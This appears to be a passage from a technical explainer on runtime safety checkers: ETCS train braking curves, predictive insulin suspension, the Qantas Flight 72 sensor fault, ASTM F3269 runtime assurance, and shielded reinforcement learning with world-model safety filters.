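A high-speed train needs several kilometres to stop, so its driver often has to start braking long before the stopping point is visible. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a common European standard for signalling and train protection, trackside equipment sends the train's computer the locations where the train must stop or slow down. The computer then forecasts how quickly the train would lose speed under emergency braking. This forecast is called a braking curve.

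Several times a second, the European Train Control System (ETCS) computer calculates how far the train would travel if emergency braking began now, and it intervenes while the train still has room to stop before the stopping point. Some older systems apply the brakes only when a train passes a red signal. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) compares these older systems to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

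#### Guaranteed braking

The curve uses a deceleration that the train is almost certain to achieve, which is lower than its normal emergency braking. For trains whose braking data engineers have stored in the computer, the calculation is

guaranteed deceleration = A × K_dry × [K_wet + w(1 − K_wet)].

- A is the nominal emergency deceleration, measured under standard conditions with all the brakes working.
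- K_dry allows for variation in brake performance on dry rails, caused for example by differences between brake pads or by failed components. Engineers can estimate it by simulating many emergency stops with random variations.
- K_wet is the share of braking performance left on slippery rails. It comes from field tests because wet rails are very hard to model.
- w runs from 0, which applies the whole reduction for wet rails, to 1, which removes it.

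The train operator supplies A and both K values. The company that runs the track chooses w and the confidence level for K_dry. In the agency's high-speed example, the confidence level is 99.9999999%, meaning that only one in a billion emergency stops on dry rails should fall short of the assumed deceleration. A separate requirement allows the ETCS equipment on the train to fail to command the brakes at most once in a billion hours.

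In this example, K_dry is about 0.8, K_wet is 0.893 and w is 0. With a nominal deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the forecast would use only 0.71. The track's 1% downhill slope reduces this by about 0.1, to about 0.62. The train would then need 5.6 kilometres to stop from 300 kilometres per hour, compared with 3.5 kilometres on level track with nominal braking.

The computer makes further worst-case assumptions when it decides where to intervene. It allows for error in the measured speed, up to 2.58% in the example. It also assumes the train keeps its current acceleration until the emergency brakes reach full force, which takes 2.5 seconds.

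#### Warning first, braking later

The driver receives several prompts before the computer intervenes. For the train in the example, travelling at 300 kilometres per hour, they come at these distances from the stopping point:

| Limit | What happens there | Distance to stopping point (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display prompts the driver to brake | 7,513 |
| Permitted speed | The train is now going too fast for its position | 6,763 |
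| Warning | A warning sounds | Between 6,763 and 6,430 |
| Emergency brake intervention | The computer orders emergency braking | 6,430 |

The gaps between these limits give the driver time to react. The driver has 9 seconds, or 750 metres of travel, to start braking after the indication, and another 4 seconds after passing the permitted-speed limit. If the driver brakes in time, the computer does not intervene.

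Some trains have an additional limit at which the computer applies the service brake, the one drivers use for ordinary stops. This prevents frequent emergency braking, which can damage the train and the track. Automatic service braking resembles the gentler correction of a barrier filter, and the emergency brake remains as a backup.

Auto GCAS and ETCS use warnings differently. An F-16 pilot may be unconscious, so Auto GCAS's recovery cannot depend on the pilot's response. The pilot may also be flying low on purpose, in which case an early warning might be a nuisance. A train driver normally expects to brake for each stop, so early prompts from ETCS are routine.

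#### The cost of caution

A train travelling at 300 kilometres per hour takes 90 seconds to cover the full 7,513 metres. A following train has to stay at least that far behind, plus an allowance for the length of the track section ahead and for delays in the signalling system. Longer braking curves therefore reduce the number of trains that can use a line.

Some of this caution comes from having less information about the train. The agency calculates the distances for the same three-coach train in two ways, starting from 160 kilometres per hour. With detailed braking data stored in the computer, the total is 2,107 metres. If staff instead enter a single percentage for the train's braking power, as they do for trains whose make-up varies, the total is 2,464 metres. The longer distance is not necessarily safer, because the second method's correction factors have no stated confidence level.

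A slow train can need as much distance to stop as a fast one. The agency's 600-metre freight train, travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, needs 2,189 metres, partly because its brakes take 12.8 seconds to build up. With traditional lineside signals, a train with weak brakes has to run more slowly because it starts braking at the same signal as every other train. Under ETCS, it can keep its speed and start braking earlier.

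Agreeing on a common calculation took more than ten years. Under an earlier version of the standard, suppliers used different formulas, so trains with identical brakes could have different stopping distances. Countries also had their own safety margins, some hidden in the braking figures that operators supplied. Engineers still want to make the calculation less conservative. The Czech signalling company AŽD argues in *ETCS Braking curves* (2024) that it could drop the assumptions that the train's speed follows a constant pattern before braking takes effect and that the brakes always take the same time to build up.

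### Predictive suspension in insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body to lower their blood glucose. An insulin pump delivers a small background flow, called basal insulin, and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Doctors usually count a level below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as low.

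Some insulin pumps receive readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. Predictive low-glucose suspension uses these readings to forecast the glucose level and stops basal insulin if the forecast is too low. The programmed insulin schedule is the primary controller, and stopping basal insulin is the backup action.

Basal-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, is one such system. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* gives its rule:

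1. Fit a straight line to recent sensor readings and extend it 30 minutes into the future.
2. Suspend basal insulin if the line falls below 80 mg/dL in that time, or if the current reading is below 70.
3. Resume delivery as soon as glucose begins to rise. A suspension lasts at least 5 minutes and at most 2 hours.

If a person's glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1.2 mg/dL per minute, the straight-line forecast reaches 74 after 30 minutes, so the pump suspends insulin delivery. If it is falling by 0.8 per minute, the forecast reaches 86 and delivery continues. The 10 mg/dL between the suspension threshold and the low-glucose limit allows for some forecast error, but the rule does not calculate a range of possible outcomes.

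Medtronic's MiniMed 640G lets the user set a low glucose limit. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, the pump suspends insulin delivery if glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the limit and the 30-minute forecast comes within 20 mg/dL of it. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, for example, it suspends delivery if the current level is 125 and the forecast is 78. Systems also differ in how they resume. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* explains that delivery may restart after a fixed interval, when the sensor reading rises, or when the forecast rises.

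Suspending insulin is a much weaker backup action than an aircraft's pull-up or a train's brakes, because insulin already in the body keeps working and the pump cannot add glucose. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* warns that suspension acts too slowly to treat hypoglycaemia that has already begun. In pregnancy, most low-glucose episodes occur 1.5 to 4 hours after a mealtime dose, so a 30-minute forecast may reveal the problem only well after the dose that caused it. The body may already be in an unrecoverable state, as defined earlier, when the check fails. Predictive suspension can make low glucose less common but cannot rule it out.

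#### A randomized trial

*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of Basal-IQ in 103 people aged 6 to 72 with type 1 diabetes. Each participant spent three weeks at home using a pump with predictive suspension and three weeks using a pump and sensor without it, in random order. Comparing each person with themselves reduces the effect of differences between people on the result.

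| Measure | With predictive suspension | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median time below 70 mg/dL | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Mean time below 70 mg/dL | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 159 | 159 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 32% | 33% |
| Severe low-glucose events | 0 | 1 |

Mean time in low glucose was 31% lower with predictive suspension, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The trial's main estimate, based on the median, was a reduction of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.1). Time in high glucose did not increase. The trial had only one severe event, too few to tell whether the system prevents severe episodes.

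The pump suspended insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, about five minutes for every minute of low glucose avoided. Many of these suspensions may have been unnecessary, but they seem to have done little harm, since mean glucose was the same in both periods. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, a smaller study of 10 people, examined 52 suspensions during which nobody ate extra carbohydrate and no hypoglycaemia occurred. Glucose later rose by an average of 23 mg/dL in the suspensions where the rise could be measured.

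Longer interruptions are more dangerous. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* lists ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids in the blood, as a possible effect of extended suspension. The two-hour maximum limits how long a faulty forecast can leave someone without basal insulin. Users can also overcorrect by eating sugar while the pump is suspended, which makes a rebound to high glucose more likely.

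*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low or predicted to be low. The studies had 1,130 participants in total, and ten were randomized. Device makers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three others.

### Comparing the three systems

| | Auto GCAS | ETCS | Predictive suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
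| Primary controller | Pilot | Driver | Programmed insulin schedule |
| Forecast | Path of a recovery over stored terrain | Loss of speed under guaranteed braking | Recent glucose trend, extended |
| How far ahead | Several seconds | More than two minutes from 300 km/h | 30 minutes |
| Backup | Roll level and pull up at 5 g | Emergency brake | Stop basal insulin |
| Cost of a missed detection | Loss of aircraft and crew | Collision or derailment | Low glucose, occasionally severe |
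| Cost of a false alarm | Interrupted mission, and pilots may switch it off | Delay, wear and fewer trains | Usually a small rise in glucose |

None of these results is evidence about learned primary controllers. Auto GCAS and ETCS supervise trained people, who rarely steer towards a mountain or ignore a stopping point, and the insulin pump follows a schedule set in advance. A neural network might propose dangerous actions far more often, or in situations that the designers of the check never considered. The proofs in the earlier sections hold for any primary controller, but the save counts, the pilots' trust and the trial results depend on which controller was being checked.

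In all three systems, a single missed detection can do more harm than a single false alarm, but repeated false alarms have different effects. F-16 pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them needlessly, so the developers gave up some safety margin and designed it to intervene only in the last 1.5 seconds.

Trains can usually stop without danger, and the standard does not leave intervention up to the driver. Railways can therefore allow for brakes performing much worse than normal. The drawback is mostly lost time and capacity every day, even when no train comes close to an accident.

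Suspending insulin needlessly usually has less serious consequences than intervening needlessly in an aircraft or train. A simple forecast that often causes unnecessary suspensions can still help, as long as the pump resumes delivery soon enough.

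## Wrong inputs, conflicting rules and certification

A checker can apply a correct rule and still send a dangerous command if its information about the current state is wrong. The forecasts in the earlier sections start from a measured state whose error stays within known bounds. A faulty sensor's error can exceed those bounds, and the checker may then respond to a danger that does not exist.

### Qantas Flight 72

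On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it twice pitched nose down without any command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces both events to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

If the angle of attack gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A330's flight-control computers therefore lower the nose when the angle passes a limit, even if the pilot is commanding something else. On Flight 72, the computers responded to an angle of 26 degrees, for which lowering the nose would have been correct, but the true angle was about 2.3 degrees.

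The aircraft had three data units, each supplying its own angle-of-attack reading. For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values. They did not do so for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The computers instead used the average of readings 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

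- They compared all three readings 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
- If reading 1 or 2 moved too far from the median, they ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- They limited how quickly the value they used could change.

The flaw was in what happened after the 1.2 seconds. The computers took one new average of readings 1 and 2 without limiting the change or comparing the readings with the median. Airbus reconstructed the first dive in a simulator:

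| Time after first spike (s) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 | False spike, lasting less than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | 26° |
| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present when they took the new average. The limit on the rate of change, which was meant to soften spikes, then slowed the return to the correct value.

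The computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft, by 10 degrees. The pilots' controls had no effect on the pitch for about 1.8 seconds. According to the ATSB, the aircraft fell 650 feet and the motion threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft also had spare flight-control computers. The first computer detected a discrepancy between its two internal channels and handed control of the elevators to another. But that computer used the same algorithm and the same faulty data, and it commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first.

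The faulty unit had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. Investigators never found out what triggered this. The unit's self-test was not designed to detect the problem, so the unit sent the false angles as valid data. Airbus had considered two sensors failing together, but its reviews and simulations had not fully covered repeated spikes from one sensor.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit with this kind of fault. When the fault recurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds and no dive followed. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added further comparisons between the sensors. The new software also rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle readings oscillate. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of this software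 by November 2009.

### Defences against false data

Redundant sensors protect against a single fault if the computer combines their readings well. With readings of 2.3, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the average is 18.4 but the median is 2.3. A median of three tolerates one wrong reading of any size, but it fails if two readings are wrong in the same direction.

Plausibility tests detect values that cannot be right. ASTM's runtime assurance standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), gives the example of a compass sensor that sends its heading as a 32-bit number. Such a number can exceed four billion, so the receiving program should reject anything outside 0 to 360 degrees.

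A range test can miss a bad sensor reading if the program applies it after averaging. The A330's stall protection switched off if the angle of attack it was using was outside −10 to 30 degrees. Averaging turned an implausible reading of 50.6 degrees into 26, which was inside the range. Testing each sensor separately against the same range would have caught that spike, but not the 16.9-degree spike that Airbus's reconstruction of the second dive also included.

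A consistency test compares each reading with what a model of the machine allows. Suppose the distance reading for the car approaching a wall falls from 2.0 to 0.5 metres in one 0.1-second cycle. The car would have to be travelling at 15 metres per second, but its speed sensor reads 1.9, so the program discards the new distance. Discarding it would be a mistake if somebody had just put a box in front of the car.

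Hobbs and colleagues also recommend heartbeat signals, which components send at regular intervals to show that they are still running. If the signals stop, the checker treats the component as failed. Heartbeat signals don't detect a component that keeps running but sends false values, as the faulty unit on Flight 72 did.

After discarding a reading, the checker can safely use the last good value for only a short time. In 1.2 seconds at 1.9 metres per second, the car would travel 2.28 metres, which is more than its original distance from the wall. The forecast therefore has to start from every state the car could have reached since the last good reading, and this set grows until the backup controller has to act.

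The checker can also stop intervening, as Auto GCAS does when a component it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a navigation failure could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Stopping makes sense here because a trained pilot still has control. If the primary controller is an unverified program, its commands would then reach the motors unchecked, so such a machine needs a backup that works with the remaining sensors. For example, a car can brake without knowing its distance from the wall.

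### Interlocks and missing rules

Even with perfect data, a checker protects only against the failures its designers have listed. Hobbs and colleagues use "innocuity" for the requirement that the checker's actions not cause unacceptable harm elsewhere in the system. In practice, designers add separate rules for matters such as equipment faults and interactions with people, although in principle they could include every relevant fact in the state and every possible harm in the failure set.

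Many of these rules are interlocks like the one on lift doors, which prevent two conditions from occurring together. In software, interlocks may be simple "if" statements or a set of operating modes with rules for changing between them.

The A330 had a rule of this kind for flight below 500 feet, where a false activation of the stall protection would have been more dangerous. The protection acted only after the measured angle of attack had exceeded the limit for two seconds. The computers rejected any unit whose reading stayed wrong for more than one second, so spikes from a single unit could not trigger it. However, the protection would also respond two seconds late to a real stall.

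Interlocks are hard to test because they can combine in many ways. Ten independent on-off conditions have 1,024 combinations, and each may change whether the checker is allowed to act. The safety proof cannot reveal a forgotten rule either, because it accepts any outcome outside the failure set.

### When two monitors disagree

Suppose a drone has one monitor that prevents it from hitting the ground and another that enforces a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. The drone is flying level at 20 metres per second towards a long ridge. The top of the ridge is 60 metres above the drone, but the geofence's ceiling is only 40 metres above the drone. The drone can climb at 5 metres per second or turn in a circle with a radius of 50 metres.

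The ground monitor's only backup manoeuvre is a climb. Clearing the ridge takes 12 seconds, so this monitor orders a climb when the ridge is 240 metres away. Eight seconds later, the drone reaches the ceiling and the geofence monitor orders it to level off.

| Design | What the drone does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground monitor has priority | Keeps climbing | Clears the ridge but goes 20 metres above the ceiling |
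| Geofence monitor has priority | Levels off at the ceiling | Hits the ridge |
| One checker for both rules | Turns at least 50 metres before the ridge | Breaks neither rule |

The integrated checker finds the turn because it searches for an action that satisfies both rules. It also intervenes later in this case because the turn needs less distance than the climb.

In other cases, it has to intervene earlier. Suppose the geofence also has side walls 80 metres apart. A U-turn needs 100 metres, so a drone between these walls cannot turn back. It must either climb through the geofence's ceiling or fly into the ridge. An integrated checker would have stopped the drone from entering this corridor.

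The overlap of two safe sets may not be safe, even though their union always is. Each state in the overlap has an action that keeps the drone clear of the ground and an action that keeps it inside the geofence, but there may be no single action that does both. To find the states that are safe under both rules, designers have to compute a new safe set from the combined failure set.

This larger calculation may be too slow or complex, and engineers have to repeat it whenever either rule changes. Fixed priorities let them verify each monitor separately and keep the final choice simple. But engineers have to choose the order in advance, and the best order may depend on the situation. For example, leaving a geofence may do no harm over empty farmland, but it could endanger an airliner if the geofence is below an airport's approach path.

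In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues credit Skoog, Hook and Ryan (2020) with an initial scheme that resolves such conflicts by comparing risks. An integrated checker also needs to rank its rules, because a strong gust could push the drone into a state where it cannot avoid breaking one.

The ASTM standard requires designs with several monitors to have an arbitrator, a component that chooses between their recommendations. It suggests picking the backup with the lowest-risk outcome but leaves the method to the designer. It covers several separate checking systems only if they do not compete for the same output, so it would not cover a drone on which an operator had installed two products that both tried to steer.

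### What has to be verified

The checker and everything it relies on need evidence of their own:

| Part | What engineers must show |
|---|---|
| Input checks | Faulty data does not reach the monitor or backup as valid data |
| Monitor | It detects an approaching failure early enough for a backup to work |
| Decision logic | It always selects exactly one controller, and switching causes no dangerous jolt |
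| Backup controller | It keeps the machine safe from every state in which it might take over |
| Model and bounds | Real disturbances and measurement errors stay within the assumed limits |
| Timing | Measuring, checking, switching and recovering take no longer than the forecast allows |

Engineers do not have to prove that the primary controller is safe, as long as a crash in its software cannot disable the checker. The primary controller can even be a commercial product whose source code they have never seen.

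The quality of the primary controller still matters if the checker or backup can fail. Suppose the backup fails in one of every 10,000 interventions. If the primary controller needs an intervention every 10 flight hours, the aircraft will have an accident about once in 100,000 hours. If it needs one every 1,000 hours, the aircraft will have an accident about once in 10 million hours. The ASTM standard therefore advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller. Nagarajan and colleagues note that a designer can take partial credit for any existing evidence about the primary controller.

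### ASTM F3269

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published the first edition of F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. ASTM expected companies to use the standard to show regulators that their unmanned aircraft were safe. Its architecture resembles Simplex but adds an input manager, which tests incoming data before the monitor or any backup uses it.

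The standard defines two limits. The outer limit encloses the states or outputs that the designers consider safe, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The monitor activates a backup at the inner limit, and the gap between the two limits must be large enough for the system to recover.

Designers must also work out the system's coverage, the conditions in which it provides protection:

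coverage = (states where at least one backup works) ∩ (states where at least one monitor works).

If a drone's monitor needs daylight and its emergency landing works only in winds below 10 metres per second, together they cover only daylight conditions with winds below that speed. Designers have to prevent operation outside these conditions or add another monitor or backup. The formula only requires that some monitor and some backup work in each state, so designers also have to show that the monitor will choose a backup suited to the danger.

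#### The 2021 revision

ASTM revised the standard after feedback from industry and certification authorities. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, say its aims included more guidance on monitors and more examples. The working group also wanted requirements that specify what a system must achieve instead of how to build it.

The revised standard's title refers to "aircraft systems" in general, although ASTM still wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft. The standard now allows a person to be the primary or backup controller. ASTM also intends it to let companies update the primary controller after certification with few changes to the approval.

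During the revision, the working group debated whether the primary controller's output should go through the input manager. In the 2021 edition, the output passes through the input manager before reaching the monitor. The output comes from an untrusted program, so the monitor needs protection from malformed output values as well as from faulty sensor data.

#### What compliance shows

To comply, a company turns the standard's general requirements into specific ones for its aircraft, adds them to the aircraft's specification, and verifies that the design meets them. Compliance is therefore evidence that the company has built the required components, worked out their coverage and accounted for delays. The standard only recommends some important measures, including keeping the false-alarm rate acceptable and preventing chatter.

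Compliance with the standard does not show that the company chose the right bounds or provide evidence about operation outside the coverage. The standard also does not cover integrating hardware and software. A separate safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the checker. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, they must develop it as rigorously as the function it protects would require. If failure of the primary controller could destroy the aircraft, the checker needs the highest level of rigor.

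Complying with the standard also does not amount to regulatory approval. In 2021, the standard noted that there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with functions of this kind. One of Nagarajan's co-authors worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, but an employee's help in drafting a standard does not commit a regulator to accepting it.

### The unfinished standard for machine learning

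Other standards bodies are working on how to develop and certify the learned component itself. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have run a joint committee on this since 2019, with contributors from industry, universities and the authorities. Its main document, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, will give guidelines for aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning.

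EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard between August and mid-September 2025. That August, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In October 2026, the document was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee also plans a report, targeted for June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Companies whose controllers were trained this way may therefore have to wait longer for guidance.

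### A near-term route to certification

Hobbs and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers. The claim has some support because runtime assurance has had a published aviation standard since 2017, while the standard for machine learning is still a draft. Engineers can also verify a simple checker with methods that regulators already know.

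Critics can object that checking only moves the difficulty into the bounds and the sensing. Flight 72 supports this objection. The flaw was in code that processed sensor data, and every checker depends on code of that kind. Airbus had developed it to the strictest software level of the time, yet the flaw went undetected for more than 15 years.

Even a very reliable sensor may not be reliable enough on its own. The fault in the A330's data unit occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, or about once in 43 million hours. If one such fault could cause a crash, that rate would be about 23 times the limit of one in a billion hours mentioned earlier. A checker would then need redundant sensors and software that combines their readings correctly.

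The same accident gives some grounds for confidence in conventional engineering. The ATSB classified its effect as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and the rules allow failures with hazardous effects up to once in 10 million hours. A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours with only this one case. One event is too few to measure the true rate precisely, so it could still be above the limit. But aircraft makers have long experience of processing data from conventional sensors, and most of the methods they need already exist.

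The near-term claim is therefore strongest where conventional sensors can measure everything the checker needs. To keep a drone clear of terrain on a stored map, the checker needs the drone's position, height and velocity. To make it land away from people, the checker also needs their locations, and the camera software that finds them may itself be a neural network. Under ASTM's rules, the backup may use only data that has passed the required checks, so the designers would need an independent way to confirm what the network detects. Without one, they must certify the network itself, which runtime assurance was supposed to avoid.

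## Learned controllers and learned forecasts

The safety proofs in the earlier sections hold for any primary controller, including a neural network, but they depend on the forecast. If engineers train only the controller and keep a forecast model they trust, the guarantee is unchanged, although the check affects what the controller learns. If they also train the forecast model, a wrong forecast can cause the checker to permit a dangerous action, and most of the earlier guarantees no longer apply.

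### Training a controller behind a check

A reinforcement learning program, or agent, learns from the rewards its actions produce. Its policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent adjusts this policy to increase its expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

Checking an agent's actions against a trusted forecast keeps it safe while it is still learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that shaping the reward, for example by subtracting some for each failure, is not enough by itself to do this.

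Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods with hard guarantees by what the check does about unsafe actions:

- **Replacement** swaps the unsafe action for a safe one, which may be the backup controller's action or a random choice.
- **Projection** changes it to the closest safe action, as barrier and predictive filters do.
- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as a pre-shield does.

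The method affects which actions the agent experiences. For example, suppose the car from the earlier sections is 2.0 metres from the wall and moving at 1.9 metres per second. Any acceleration up to 0.026 metres per second squared is safe. An untrained agent might choose uniformly from the range between full braking (−1) and full acceleration (1), so about 49% of its choices would be unsafe.

| Method | What happens to the unsafe 49% |
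|---|---|
| Replacement by the backup | The car brakes fully every time |
| Replacement at random | The car uses any safe acceleration, all equally likely |
| Projection | The car accelerates at exactly 0.026 every time |
| Masking | The agent never chooses these actions |

With projection, almost half of the agent's experience comes from the very edge of the safe range. Random replacement spreads the experience evenly, which helps the agent explore but makes it harder to use what it has already learned.

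Masking is simple if the agent chooses from a list of actions. Suppose it gives accelerating a probability of 50%, coasting 30% and braking 20%. If the check rules out accelerating, the program scales the other two up to 60% and 40%. Agents that estimate the long-term value of each action also need to mask the actions available in the next state. Otherwise, an agent might head for a state because of an action that the check will never allow there.

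Continuous actions are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the agent's range of actions to fit inside the safe range, but their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the car, this leaves only accelerations between −0.026 and 0.026, so the agent could no longer brake hard. One cycle later, there might be no such range.

### Which action gets the credit

After each cycle, the learning program stores the action, the reward and the resulting state. If the check has changed the action, the designers have to decide which version to store. Suppose the car's agent proposes full acceleration, the check reduces it to 0.026, and the reward is the distance covered, which is 0.19 metres. Krasowski and colleagues list four options, shown here with a penalty of 0.05 for an override:

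| What the program stores | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1 | 0.19 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 1 | 0.14 |
| Executed action | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| Both | 1 and 0.026 | 0.14 and 0.19 |

Storing the proposed action without a penalty credits full acceleration with the result of near-coasting, so the agent never learns that its proposal was dangerous. Storing the executed action records what happened, and it works for off-policy algorithms because they can learn from any action. It does not suit on-policy algorithms, which assume that each stored action came from the agent's current policy and not from the check.

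Designers who use projection can make the penalty proportional to the size of the correction. With a mask over a list of actions, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so there is no correction to penalize.

### Violations and rewards in training

In 2022, Krasowski and colleagues ran the first side-by-side test of the three methods, using five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a four-rotor drone. Every method kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average and is comparatively simple to build, and penalizing overrides improved the results further. Both tasks only require the machine to stay near one position, so the ranking may not hold for tasks such as driving.

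In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer used the software described earlier to compare learning with and without a shield. In their first task, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile slopes. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. One shield masked actions with a risk above 1%, and a stricter one used a limit of 0.1%.

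With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling in throughout training, so reward was poor evidence of safety.

In the second task, the agent had to reach a goal while an opponent patrolled the area. The shield allowed no risk and was computed for an opponent that makes the worst possible moves. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low.

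These results, averaged over five runs, come from favourable conditions. The software generated the shield's model directly from the simulated environment, so the forecast contained no modelling error. Failures also reduced the agent's reward in both tasks, so the shield and the reward favoured the same behaviour. Könighofer and colleagues say that enforcing safety can improve performance in such cases. In the "gravity" task described earlier, where the rewards were near the danger, keeping the agent safe removed nearly all its reward.

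### Relying on the check

An agent trained behind a check may be unsafe without it. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield guarantees safety only while it is in use. For the car, a policy that always commands full acceleration could earn a very high reward with a projecting filter, because the filter turns every command into the fastest safe action. Without the filter, a car starting at rest 2.0 metres from the wall would hit it at 2 metres per second under the same policy.

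Masking can have a similar effect. The agent never carries out a masked action, so it gets no evidence about what the action does. If engineers later remove the mask, the agent may choose that action for no good reason.

Penalizing overrides encourages the agent to propose safe actions itself, much as retraining was meant to do in Neural Simplex. However, a large penalty might make the agent avoid useful actions near the edge of the safe set. Pranger and Könighofer's results for shielded agents come from training with the shield on, so they do not show how much those agents relied on it.

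### World models

A trusted forecast requires a model of the machine and a definition of failure, and for some tasks neither is practical. A robot picking up an open bag of sweets cannot see where the sweets are inside it, and the way a soft bag folds is extremely hard to describe in equations. Yet anyone can tell from a photograph whether the sweets have spilled.

A world model learns to forecast from recorded images and actions. It has two parts:

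- The encoder turns an image o into a latent, z = E(o). A latent is a list of numbers that summarises the image.
- The dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action, z′ = f(z, u).

The latent replaces the state x used in earlier sections. A program can feed each predicted latent back into the dynamics model to forecast many steps ahead without generating any images.

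Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model. In one experiment, each image contained about 49,000 numbers and the latent had 544.

The designers first label recorded images as failures or not. They use the labels to train a classifier ℓ(z) to be negative for latents that show a failure. They then apply the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation to latents:

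V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over u V(f(z, u)) }.

If V(z) is negative, the model forecasts a failure whatever the robot does. No grid can cover 544 variables, so the designers train a neural network to approximate V by reinforcement learning. The training uses predicted latents instead of new trials, so it requires no more spills. It also produces a backup policy meant to keep V as high as possible.

At run time, the filter forecasts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. It permits the action if V of that latent is above a threshold, and otherwise applies the backup policy. In the robot experiments, the researchers set this threshold to 0.3 or 0.4 instead of zero, which leaves room for errors and delays.

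This formula uses the model's prediction, or an average over several possible predictions, instead of the minimum over disturbances in the earlier Hamilton-Jacobi formula. As a result, only the threshold makes the check conservative.

### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The image-based filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a network that received the car's true position and heading. The researchers then chose 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based backup policy avoided it from 240 of them, compared with 246 for the policy that used the true state.

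They also trained a world model on recordings that contained no right turns. Because of this gap, the resulting filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle.

In a second simulation, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may push or tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. The comparison filter used the same world model but estimated the risk of a violation, and the researchers tried two limits on that risk. Each row of the table covers 50 runs.

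| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk estimate, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |

The filter also detected failures before they were visible. In one recorded sequence, the classifier ℓ identified a failure only at step 28, after the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

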